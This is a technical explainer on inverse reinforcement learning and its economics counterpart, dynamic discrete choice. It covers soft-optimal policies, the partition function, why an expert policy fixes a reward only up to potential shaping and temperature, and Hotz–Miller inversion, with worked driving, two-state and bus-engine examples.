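# Recovering rewards and soft Q-functions from expert policies

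## Rewards, soft Q-functions and the partition function

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is pursuing from how it acts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number that scores each step, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that maximises the total. This works well for chess, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, but poorly for tasks like scrambling an egg, which most people can do but hardly anyone could write a reward for. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), both to teach machines from demonstrations and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

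Economists had by then spent more than a decade on nearly the same problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

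### A driver at a junction

A driver's trip home from work can be modelled as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The *state* s is the junction where the car is, plus anything else that affects what happens next, such as the hour and the traffic. The *action* a is the road the driver takes. The *transition* probabilities P(s'|s,a) give the chance of reaching each next state s', which is uncertain because the same road may be clear one day and jammed the next. The *reward* r(s,a) is the immediate payoff for that stretch of road, which falls with the time taken and the toll and might rise with the view. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. The driver's *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of choosing each road in each state.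 "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

The forward problem is to find the best policy for a given reward. The inverse problem is to recover the reward from the driver's policy, or from a record of the roads the driver took. Kang (2026) points out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that such a record contains states, actions and next states, but no rewards.

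In the standard theory, the best policy is deterministic except when there are ties, so a driver following it takes the same road at a given junction every day. But real drivers vary. If one of them takes the motorway on seven days out of ten, under the standard theory this can only be indifference or error. In a model of choice that allows for some variation, the seven-to-three split gives information about *how much* better the motorway is.

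### From a reward to a soft-optimal policy

The usual way to build in variation is to pay the agent for it. Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how spread out a set of probabilities is; it is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Suppose the expert maximises the discounted sum of r + αH, where the temperature α sets how much randomness is worth in units of reward. Write V(s) for the best total available from state s, and Q(s,a) for the total from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. Then

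Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

and the choice left at state s is a choice of probabilities:

V(s) = max over π of { Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + αH(π) }.

Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, with a multiplier η to make the probabilities add up to one, gives Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) − α − η = 0. The last two terms are the same for every action, so π(a|s) must be proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α):

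π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s,a')/α).

This is the *softmax* policy, and an expert who follows it is *soft-optimal*. Putting it back into the expression for V gives

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α).

The equations for Q and V are the soft Bellman equations, where Q is the soft Q-function and V is the soft value. Taking the logarithm of the policy gives α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is called the soft advantage. Methods that recover values from a policy start from this identity.

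If the motorway has Q = −20 and the back road has Q = −22, in minutes, and α = 2, the driver takes the motorway with probability 0.73 and V is about −19.4. V is slightly higher than the motorway's Q because it includes the bonus for variety. At α = 0.5 the probability of taking the motorway rises to 0.98 and V is practically −20. At α = 10 the driver chooses the two roads with nearly equal probability. V always lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus α times the logarithm of the number of actions, so as α shrinks to zero, V approaches the ordinary maximum used in the standard theory.

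Kang proves that each soft Bellman update shrinks the distance between any two candidate Q-functions to at most γ times its previous value, so repeated updates converge to a single Q-function for each reward. Each reward therefore determines one policy, but many rewards lead to the same policy.

V also contains the entropy of future choices, so a soft-optimal driver favours junctions with several good onward routes. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with rules that consider randomness only at the present step. The distinction matters for inference. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2007, uses the same softmax formula, but with the ordinary Q-function instead of the soft one. Rawat and Rust observe that this amounts to treating variation in the expert's choices as error.

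### The economists' route to the same equations

Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own choices, and the economic model doesn't assume that they do. In that model, each road a has a private extra payoff ε(a) that is drawn before each choice and might reflect an errand on the way or low sun in the eyes. The driver knows these shocks and takes the road with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). The choice is therefore deterministic, and it looks random to the analyst only because the analyst doesn't know the shocks.

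Now assume that the shocks are independent across roads and days and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell shape that arises in the statistics of extremes. With location m and scale α, the probability that a shock falls below x is exp(−exp(−(x − m)/α)). The best option falls below x only if every option does, so the probabilities multiply:

P(best option ≤ x) = exp( −exp(−(x − m)/α) · Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α) ).

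The value of the best option follows another Gumbel distribution with the same scale and a location shifted by α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α). If m is chosen so that the shocks average zero, the expected value of the best option equals the soft value V(s). A similar integral gives the softmax formula for the probability that option a is best. Both soft Bellman equations follow from these two results.

Kang states the equivalence as a theorem for a finite set of actions and α = 1. Under either account, the same reward and discount factor produce the same Q, policy and distribution of observed data. Shocks with a non-zero mean shift Q by a constant but do not change the policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that setting γ = 0 gives the static logit model that Daniel McFadden introduced in the 1970s. It also explains that α is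 commonly set to 1 because doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves every probability unchanged, so the two scales cannot be inferred separately from behaviour.

The accounts differ in what the entropy term means. In the economic account, it is payoff that the analyst does not observe. The average shock on the chosen action is −α log π(a|s), so on days when the driver in the example takes the back road, the unobserved payoff of that road averages about 2.6 minutes. No amount of data on states and actions can distinguish this driver from one who likes variety, but the economic account's assumptions are easier to inspect. For example, week-long roadworks that the analyst cannot see would violate the assumption that shocks are independent from day to day. Rawat and Rust concede that both independence and the Gumbel shape are restrictive, and that computational convenience is a large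 part of their appeal.

### The partition function and its two costs

The denominator of the softmax formula is the partition function,

Z(s) = Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α),

with an integral in place of the sum when actions are continuous, as a steering angle is. It makes the probabilities add up to one. Since V(s) = α log Z(s), anyone who knows the partition function at a state knows the soft value there, and the reverse. The name comes from statistical physics, and so does the habit of calling −Q/α an energy: likely actions have low energy. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, place soft-optimal policies in a wide family of models with this form, and the family has a common weakness. Writing down an energy is easy. Computing its partition function usually is not.

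For two roads, Z is a sum of two terms. For a robot arm with seven joints, a grid of twenty settings per joint has 1.28 billion points, and the sum must be recomputed at every state. Haarnoja and colleagues estimate the integral over continuous actions by sampling actions and averaging exp(Q/α) divided by the probability of drawing each one. Uniform sampling scales poorly with the number of dimensions, because most draws land where exp(Q/α) is negligible. A low temperature makes this worse by concentrating the probability in a smaller region. Sampling from the policy itself would work much better, but it is also intractable for a general Q, so they train a second network to produce approximate samples. *Boosting Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning via One-Step Flow Matching* (2026) describes another common workaround, projecting the policy onto a class with a tractable normaliser. The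 obvious choice, a Gaussian, has only one peak, so it cannot represent a driver who passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half.

The second cost appears when the reward is the unknown. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, gives each whole trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward (taking α = 1). The partition function now runs over every trajectory the environment allows. Fitting reward parameters θ by maximum likelihood means maximising

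(average reward of the demonstrations under θ) − log Z(θ).

The first term is easy. The derivative of the second is an average over the behaviour that would be soft-optimal *if θ were the true reward*. Say the reward has a weight on kilometres of motorway, the expert drives 2 of them per trip, and a soft-optimal driver with the current weight would drive 5. The weight should come down. But finding the 5 meant solving a control problem, and once the weight has moved, the 5 is out of date. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, write the whole procedure as

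min over r, max over π of { E_π[r] + αH(π) − E_expert[r] },

where the inner maximisation is a full reinforcement-learning problem and the outer step changes the reward it must solve. This alternation is the reward-policy loop.

Much of the field's history has been an effort to reduce the computation the loop requires. John Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm, from the 1980s, solved the soft Bellman equations exactly for every trial value of the parameters, with computation per step that grows with the cube of the number of states. Ziebart's first method did much the same by dynamic programming. It predicted nearly 80 percent of held-out routes taken by Pittsburgh taxi drivers, but it needed a small discrete map and known transitions. Finn, Levine and Abbeel's *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) estimated Z from sampled trajectories and improved the sampling policy only a little between reward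 updates, which was enough for a real robot to learn to place a dish in a rack. Adversarial methods, beginning with generative adversarial imitation learning in 2016, train a classifier to tell expert behaviour from the learner's while the learner trains to fool it. A 2018 variant structures the classifier so that a reward can be extracted from it under restrictive conditions. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016), Finn, Christiano and colleagues proved that guided cost learning is adversarial training with a particular classifier, in which log Z is a single learned bias term. Later single-loop methods take only one or a few policy steps per reward update. All of these methods still train a policy and a reward against each other, which Chen and colleagues blame for both the heavy computation and the instability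 of training.

### A known policy and a finite set of demonstrations

The phrase "given the expert's policy" can refer to the policy itself or to a set of demonstrated trajectories, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) allows either in its definition of the problem. Ng and Russell had already treated these cases separately, giving two algorithms for a policy known in full and a third for the case they considered more realistic, in which only a finite number of trajectories is observed.

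The full policy gives α log π(a|s) for every action in every state, but with only demonstrations this quantity must first be estimated, typically by *behaviour cloning*, which fits a policy to the recorded actions by supervised learning, without using rewards. Rare actions are a problem because the logarithm magnifies small differences between probabilities near zero. Suppose the driver never took the back road in 100 recorded trips. This would happen about one time in eight if the true probability were 2 percent, and nine times in ten if it were 0.1 percent. The soft advantage of the back road is −3.9α at 2 percent and −6.9α at 0.1 percent, and a naive probability estimate of zero would make it minus infinity.

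Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, work out how such errors carry over to the reward. Their procedure clones the policy, takes logarithms and reconstructs one particular reward consistent with the result. They avoid the infinity by requiring every candidate policy to give each action at least some minimum probability, and their error bound grows with the logarithm of one over that minimum. If there are d state variables and the soft Q-function has smoothness β (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), the squared error of the reward falls as N^(−2β/(2β+d)) in the number of observations N, up to logarithmic factors. For β = 2, halving the squared error takes about three times as much data with two state variables and 64 times as much with twenty. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent,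 so no estimator can achieve a better one without further assumptions.

The transitions may also be unknown. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that most algorithms take them as given, though in many applications the learner must estimate them from samples too. They enter through the soft Bellman equation, r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')], where the expectation depends on where each road leads. Even an analyst who knew Q and V exactly would need to know where a road leads to compute its reward, and this includes roads the expert hardly ever takes.

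## What an expert policy determines and what it leaves open

We assume for now that the expert is soft-optimal and that the analyst knows the transitions, the discount factor γ, the temperature α and the expert's exact policy, including the probability of every action in every state. Nobody has this much information in practice, and it still isn't enough to determine the reward, because one number per state remains unknown.

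### What the action probabilities fix

The starting point is the log-policy identity, which equates the scaled logarithm of the policy with the soft advantage:

α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The analyst knows the left side. The right side has two unknowns, but V(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it drops out when the identity for action b is subtracted from the identity for action a:

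Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = α log [π(a|s)/π(b|s)].

The policy therefore fixes the differences in Q between actions in the same state. The driver with α = 2 takes the motorway with probability 0.73 and the back road with probability 0.27. The logarithm of the ratio is 1, and multiplying it by α shows that the motorway is 2 minutes better. This calculation doesn't require knowing where the roads lead or how patient the driver is. But Q-values of −50 and −52 would produce the same probabilities as −20 and −22, and we can't use these probabilities to compare a road at this junction with a road at another.

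The 2 minutes are also a difference in *long-run* value. Perhaps the motorway is faster on this stretch, or perhaps it is slower and ends at a junction with better onward routes. Writing out Q with the soft Bellman equation shows the two possibilities mixed together:

α log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s).

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out which comparison a record of choices supports in the economists' model. Suppose the back road is the reference option, and the analyst knows the discount factor γ and the distribution of the shocks. The choice probabilities then determine the difference in value between two courses of action. One is to take the motorway today, the back road tomorrow and the best road from then on. The other is to take the back road on both days and the best road from then on. The choice probabilities do not determine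 the difference between the two roads in today's reward, unless γ = 0 and the driver ignores the future.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) counts how many degrees of freedom in the reward an expert policy leaves open. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, n fewer than needed. If the states are 100 junctions and the actions are the five roads at each, the policy supplies 400 numbers for 500 unknowns.

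### A reward that fits any policy

Any policy that gives every action a positive probability (a policy with *full support*) is soft-optimal for some reward, and finding one takes no work. Set

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s)

and guess that the soft value is zero everywhere. The continuation term γE[V(s')] then vanishes, so Q(s,a) is also α log π(a|s). The soft value comes out as

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α) = α log Σ π(a|s) = α log 1 = 0,

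which confirms the guess. The softmax policy is exp(Q(s,a)/α) divided by 1, which is π(a|s). Each reward has only one solution to the soft Bellman equations, so this reward cannot lead to any other policy.

This reward assigns each action the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it in the current state. The entropy bonus cancels the expected reward, so every state has a soft value of exactly zero and the expert has no reason to look ahead. The reward is a valid solution to the inverse problem, but it doesn't explain the expert's behaviour because it only restates the policy.

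If the reward is unrestricted, soft optimality is consistent with almost any policy. Even a driver who picked roads by rolling a loaded die would be soft-optimal for some reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when an expert is not soft-optimal, the model still implies a well-defined reward, but this need not be the reward the expert is pursuing. A policy can contradict the model only if the reward is restricted, for example by requiring it to be linear in a few features.

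The calculation also never used the discount factor γ, so the same reward fits the same policy for every value of γ, including zero. How patient the expert is therefore cannot be inferred from the policy alone. Magnac and Thesmar credit this point to Charles Manski, who proved in 1993 that every dynamic model of this kind has a static counterpart that fits the same choices. The policy doesn't determine the distribution of the shocks either. With Gumbel shocks of scale 1, an 80–20 split between two options means a difference in value of 1.39. If the difference between the two shocks were normal with the same standard deviation, the same split would mean a difference in value of 1.53.

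The trivial reward also turns behaviour cloning into a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. If the min-max objective behind the reward-policy loop is restricted to rewards of the form α log p(a|s), where p is a candidate policy, the inner maximum is the soft value at the start, which is zero. The objective then reduces to the negative of the expert's average reward, which is −α times the average log-probability that p gives to the expert's actions. Behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood minimises the same quantity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves the equivalence for problems with a finite horizon, and it holds for a finite set of demonstrations as well as for unlimited data. The loop is no longer needed, but the resulting reward adds no information to the cloned policy.

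### Every other reward that fits

Fix the transitions, the discount factor and the temperature. Two rewards r₁ and r₂ have the same soft-optimal policy if and only if some function Φ of the state satisfies

r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')]

for every state and action. This is potential shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that adding such a term leaves the optimal policies of ordinary reinforcement learning unchanged. The term works like a refundable deposit. An expert who moves to state s' pays γΦ(s') now and gets Φ(s') back one step later, when discounting has reduced it to γΦ(s'). Over a whole trajectory the payments cancel in pairs and only Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. No choice of action can alter that amount.

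*Shaping leaves the policy unchanged.* Kang proves this direction by checking a guess. Let Q and V belong to the reward r, let r̃ = r + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')], and guess that the new soft Q-function is Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s). Adding the same number to every action's Q raises the soft value by that number, because the factor exp(Φ(s)/α) comes out of the sum:

Ṽ(s) = α log Σ exp((Q(s,a) + Φ(s))/α) = V(s) + Φ(s).

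Putting this into the soft Bellman equation for r̃ gives

r̃(s,a) + γE[Ṽ(s')] = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] + γE[V(s')] + γE[Φ(s')] = Q(s,a) + Φ(s).

The right side equals Q̃, so the guess solves the equation, and it is the only solution. The factor exp(Φ(s)/α) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax formula and cancels, which leaves π.

*Nothing but shaping leaves the policy unchanged.* Suppose r₁ and r₂ both lead to π, with soft values V₁ and V₂. The log-policy identity holds for each of them, and the left side is the same:

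r₁(s,a) + γE[V₁(s')] − V₁(s) = α log π(a|s) = r₂(s,a) + γE[V₂(s')] − V₂(s).

Rearranging gives

r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = [V₁(s) − V₂(s)] − γE[V₁(s') − V₂(s')],

which is potential shaping with Φ = V₁ − V₂. This completes the proof.

Since the trivial reward has a soft value of zero, comparing any other reward with it gives a formula for the whole family:

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

Here V can be any function of the state. Cao and colleagues prove that each choice of V gives exactly one reward with that soft value and that policy. They compare the chosen V with the soft value the reward produces, taking the difference at each state. The soft Bellman equation implies that the smallest difference is at least γ times itself and the largest is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the smallest cannot be negative and the largest cannot be positive, so every difference is zero.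 The n numbers missing from the count are therefore the soft values of the n states.

Magnac and Thesmar had reached an equivalent conclusion for two-period choice models nearly twenty years earlier. If the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and both the present utility and the future value of one reference option, exactly one set of utilities for the other options fits the data. Other choices of these fixed quantities fit the data equally well. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to continuous states and actions, where changes to the reward in places the expert never visits also cannot be detected from the expert's behavior.

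If the reward can also depend on the next state, the expert policy leaves more of it undetermined, because only the reward's average over next states enters Q. Suppose a road is clear half the time and jammed half the time. A driver who loses 10 minutes when it is clear and 30 when it is jammed behaves just like a driver who loses 20 either way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "redistribution over the next state" for changes to the reward that preserve this average. They prove that soft-optimal policies determine such a reward exactly up to potential shaping and redistribution.

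An expert who never errs leaves much more ambiguity than this. A perfectly optimal policy shows which actions are best but not by how much. A constant reward is consistent with any such policy because it makes every action optimal. A reward of 1 for the observed action and 0 for all others is also consistent with it. Skalse and Abate show that perfectly optimal behaviour does not generally determine how the reward ranks the other policies, except in a problem with one state and two actions. Soft-optimal behaviour does determine this ranking, because the variation in the expert's choices provides the extra information.

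### Two states worked in full

Take two states, 1 and 2, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the expert in the same state and "move" takes it to the other, with certainty in both cases. Let γ = 0.5 and α = 1. The expert moves out of state 1 with probability 0.8 and stays in state 2 with probability 0.8. Since log 0.8 = −0.223 and log 0.2 = −1.609, the formula for the family gives

r(1, stay) = −1.609 + 0.5V(1)

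r(1, move) = −0.223 + V(1) − 0.5V(2)

r(2, stay) = −0.223 + 0.5V(2)

r(2, move) = −1.609 + V(2) − 0.5V(1).

The four rewards depend on two free numbers, V(1) and V(2), so two further conditions will pick out one reward function. Suppose moving earns nothing in either state. Setting the second and fourth lines to zero gives V(1) − 0.5V(2) = 0.223 and V(2) − 0.5V(1) = 1.609, so V(1) = 1.370 and V(2) = 2.295. Staying then earns −0.924 in state 1 and +0.924 in state 2.

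If the analyst instead decides that staying earns nothing, the first and third lines give V(1) = 3.219 and V(2) = 0.446, and moving earns +2.773 from state 1 and −2.773 from state 2.

| Reward | Stay in 1 | Move from 1 | Stay in 2 | Move from 2 | V(1) | V(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log π | −1.609 | −0.223 | −0.223 | −1.609 | 0 | 0 |
| "Move" earns zero | −0.924 | 0 | 0.924 | 0 | 1.370 | 2.295 |
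| "Stay" earns zero | 0 | 2.773 | 0 | −2.773 | 3.219 | 0.446 |

The last two rows lead to the same behaviour. If moving earns zero, Q in state 1 is 0 + 0.5 × 2.295 = 1.147 for moving and −0.924 + 0.5 × 1.370 = −0.239 for staying. The difference is 1.386, or log 4, so the odds of moving are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If staying earns zero, Q is 2.996 for moving and 1.609 for staying, and the difference is again log 4. In state 2, the same calculations give a difference of log 4 in favour of staying. The two rewards differ by potential shaping with Φ(1) = 1.848 and Φ(2) = −1.848.

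The two rewards describe very different preferences. Under the first, the expert likes being in state 2 and dislikes being in state 1, and moving between them carries no reward of its own. Under the second, the expert doesn't mind which state it is in, but gains from leaving state 1 and loses the same amount by returning. The better starting state also differs, since V is higher in state 2 under the first reward and in state 1 under the second. Observing this expert in this environment, for however long, cannot show which reward is correct.

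### An offset in Q and an offset in the reward

Adding a state-dependent offset to Q does not change the policy, but adding the same offset to the reward can. The statement that "the reward is known up to a function of the state", which people sometimes use as a summary, is therefore wrong, or at least omits half of the shaping term.

Adding 1 to both Q-values in state 2 leaves the difference between them at log 4, so the policy stays the same. The reward that goes with the new Q differs from the old one by shaping with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 1. Staying in state 2 earns 0.5 more, moving out of it earns 1 more, and moving into it from state 1 earns 0.5 less. This reduction exactly cancels the extra attraction that state 2 would otherwise have.

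Adding 1 to both *rewards* in state 2, with no entry charge, changes the policy. Under the trivial reward, the two states have equal value because both offer the same choice between −0.223 for ending up in state 2 and −1.609 for ending up in state 1. With the bonus, V(2) is exactly 1 higher than V(1), so ending up in state 2 is worth an extra γ × 1 = 0.5. The log-odds of moving out of state 1 therefore rise from 1.386 to 1.886, the odds rise from 4 to about 6.6, and π(move|1) rises from 0.80 to about 0.868. The probability of staying in state 2 rises by the same amount. Adding the bonus to either of the other rewards in the table gives the same policy, because they differ from the trivial reward only by shaping, and adding the same bonus to both rewards leaves that difference unchanged.

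A bonus that depends only on the state leaves the expert policy unchanged when it can be written as Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] with the same value for every action. A bonus of c in every state always qualifies, with Φ = c/(1 − γ). In the two-state example, only constant bonuses qualify. The bonus in state 1 must equal Φ(1) − 0.5Φ(1) for staying and Φ(1) − 0.5Φ(2) for moving, so Φ(1) must equal Φ(2).

When Q is recovered only up to an unknown offset, the reward computed from r = Q − γE[V(s')] depends on where V comes from. If V is computed from the same Q, it contains the same offset, and the error in the reward is only a shaping term. If V comes from somewhere else and lacks the offset, the reward gains a state-only bonus, and the optimal policy for that reward may differ from the expert's.

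### The unknown temperature

The results so far assume that the analyst knows α. Without it, the policy determines only r/α, because both soft Bellman equations, once divided by α, depend on the reward and the temperature only through that ratio. If the expert in the example had α = 10, staying would earn −9.24 and +9.24 under the first reward normalisation instead of −0.924 and +0.924. An expert with large rewards and a high temperature can behave exactly like one with small rewards and a low temperature. It is therefore unsafe to use recovered rewards to compare how strongly two people care about something, unless there is some reason to think that they share a temperature.

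For many purposes the scale doesn't matter. Skalse and Abate show that, apart from the shaping and redistribution that the policy leaves open anyway, assuming the wrong α only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant, and this doesn't change the ranking of all policies by total reward. An outside fact can fix the scale. Suppose two lanes lead to the same place in the same time, but one has a £3 toll, and the driver picks the free lane 95 percent of the time. The Q-values differ by £3 and the log-odds of picking the free lane are 2.94, so α is £3/2.94, or about £1.

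### Same environment, same answers

The shaping ambiguity is harmless too, as long as the environment stays the same. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that all rewards consistent with the expert's policy give the same difference in value between any two policies, given the same transitions and discount factor. By the refund argument, shaping changes the value of both policies by the same starting amount, which cancels when one value is subtracted from the other.

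An expert starting in state 1 could move to state 2 and stay there, or remain in state 1 forever. Leaving out entropy, the discounted totals are 0.924 for moving and −1.848 for staying under the reward that gives zero for moving. They are 2.773 and 0 under the reward that gives zero for staying, and −0.446 and −3.219 under the trivial reward, log π. The difference is 2.77 in all three cases, so log π is enough to determine which of two policies the expert's reward favours in the existing environment.

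No observation at γ = 0.5 can distinguish the three rewards, but they lead to different policies when the environment changes. Suppose the expert becomes more patient, and γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If moving earns zero, the probability of moving out of state 1 rises from 0.8 to 0.853, because the future rewards for staying in state 2 count for more. If staying earns zero, the probability falls to 0.569, because the later penalty for moving back from state 2 counts for more. Under the trivial reward, it stays at 0.8.

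Skalse and Abate turn this into a general negative result. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike. In the original environment, all rewards consistent with a soft-optimal policy are at distance 0 from one another. Change the discount factor at all, and the consistent rewards span the full range of the scale, provided actions have some influence on where the expert goes. To see how a tiny change can do this, take a consistent reward r and add k times a shaping term, where k is any number. Under a new discount factor γ' the sum equals

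r(s,a) + k{Φ(s) − γ'E[Φ(s')]} + k(γ' − γ)E[Φ(s')].

The middle term is shaping for the new discount factor, so it does not change the optimal policy. The last term adds reward for reaching states with high Φ. Because k can be arbitrarily large, this term can outweigh r however close γ' is to γ.

This is a worst case that occurs only with enormous rewards. At γ = 0.51, the two normalised rewards in the example give predicted probabilities of 0.801 and 0.796, which are nearly the same. An analyst with good reason to think the true reward is moderate in size can put some trust in predictions for small changes, but has less reason to trust predictions for large ones.

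Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for changed transitions, this time by redistributing reward over the next state. A driver who loses 10 minutes on a clear road and 30 on a jammed one is indistinguishable from a driver who always loses 20, as long as jams occur exactly half the time. If jams occur nine times out of ten, the first driver expects to lose 28 minutes, while the second still expects to lose 20.

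Cao and colleagues argue that such predictions are often the reason for recovering a reward. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when economic policy changes, so a model fitted to their old decisions will mispredict the new ones. A cloned policy and log π used as a reward both have this defect. To avoid it, the analyst has to supply the missing number for each state from a source other than the expert policy, for example by specifying that one known action earns zero reward.

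## Inverting action probabilities under a stated reward normalisation

Econometricians usually fill in the missing numbers with an explicit assumption, called the reward normalisation, that sets the reward of one action in every state. This action is called the *anchor action*. They then solve for the rewards of all the other actions using estimates of the expert's action probabilities.

The original case is John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who managed bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided whether to keep running each bus's engine or replace it. The state is the mileage since the last replacement. A worn engine costs more to run, but a new one is expensive, and Rust wanted to infer these costs from when Zurcher replaced engines. He described the costs with a few parameters and estimated them with his nested fixed-point algorithm, which solves the soft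 Bellman equations repeatedly. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to avoid these repeated solutions by starting from the action probabilities.

### Solving for the soft value through one action

Call the anchor action a₀ and its declared reward g(s), which is often zero. Differences in log-probability already give each action's Q relative to that of the anchor, a step known as *Hotz–Miller inversion*. This leaves Q(s,a₀) to find, one number per state. Kang obtains it by writing Q(s,a₀) in two ways. The log-policy identity gives V(s) + α log π(a₀|s), and the soft Bellman equation gives g(s) + γE[V(s')|s,a₀]. Setting them equal gives

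V(s) = g(s) − α log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s')|s,a₀].

The only unknown is V, and the equation is linear in it, with no sum of exponentials. It is the equation for the long-run value of always taking the anchor action, with a reward of g(s) − α log π(a₀|s) at each step. The term −α log π(a₀|s) measures how much the expert gains from having the other actions available. It is large when the expert seldom takes the anchor, because the alternatives must then be good. Since γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one bounded solution. Inverting the action probabilities then gives Q for the other actions, and the reward is r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')].

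A small version of the bus problem has three mileage levels, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. An engine that is not replaced moves up one level each month until it reaches high mileage, where it stays. Replacing it gives the bus a low-mileage engine the next month. Suppose the manager replaces 1 percent of low-mileage engines each month, 5 percent of medium ones and 20 percent of high ones, and the analyst sets the reward for replacing to zero. At low mileage, V = 4.605 + 0.9V, so V(low) = 46.05. Substituting this value into the equations for the other two levels gives V(medium) = 44.44 and V(high) = 43.06. The rewards for running the engine are then 6.04 at low mileage, 5.64 at medium and 4.08 at high.

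Replacing an engine isn't free, so it is easier to read the rewards after subtracting 6.04 from each, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. The running costs are then 0, 0.40 and 1.96, and the replacement cost is 6.04. This also resolves an apparent disagreement about Rust's model. Kang treats the replacement cost as given, while *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* treats it as a coefficient to estimate. Both descriptions work in the small example because the assumption that replacement costs the same at every mileage determines the reward up to a constant that can be chosen freely.

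In practice, the difficult part is estimating the expectation over next states. Hotz and Miller estimate the transition probabilities and simulate long runs of anchor actions. Errors in these estimates build up over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the probabilities are hard to estimate well when the state has many variables. Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt later avoided the transition model by repeatedly adjusting V using the next states in the data. One of their two methods can diverge because the data come from the expert, while the equation is for a policy that always takes the anchor action.

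Kang shows the danger with two states and no rewards. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. The model can only represent their values as θ and 2θ, and the correct value of θ is 0. With γ = 0.99 and 99 percent of the data from state 1, nearly every update pulls θ towards 0.99 × 2θ = 1.98θ, so θ grows without limit.

### Early machine-learning versions

*Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit et al., 2020) presents a similar inversion from machine learning. Its *inverse action-value iteration* also starts from log-probability differences, but it computes future value with the ordinary maximum instead of the soft one. At each state with n actions, it sets up n linear equations, each relating one action's reward to the average reward of the others. If the task has an end, the algorithm can work backwards from the final states and solve each state's equations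 once.

"Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints" tests its inverse action-value iteration algorithm on Objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid where coloured objects determine the reward. The learned policy lost 0.09 in value under the true reward, compared with 11.58 for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and the algorithm ran in under two minutes instead of eight hours. The expert followed exactly the choice rule that the algorithm assumes, which gave the algorithm an advantage.

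Kalweit and colleagues say that the method can recover the true reward in closed form. This is too strong, because their appendix shows that the n equations have rank n − 1, so adding a constant to all the rewards at a state gives another solution. They suggest a least-squares solver. If it returns the smallest-norm solution, the rewards average zero at every state, which is a reward normalisation that comes from the solver and is never stated.

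Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020), in *Deep PQR*, kept the anchor action explicit. Their method, DeepPQR, is named for the order in which it estimates the policy, Q and the reward. It first estimates the policy, for example with an adversarial method, and uses only the resulting probabilities. It then estimates Q for the anchor action with a neural network, recovers the other Q-values from log-probability differences, and fits the reward with another regression. The Q-step trains only on transitions where the expert took the anchor action, so it has little data when the expert rarely takes that action.

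### GenPQR

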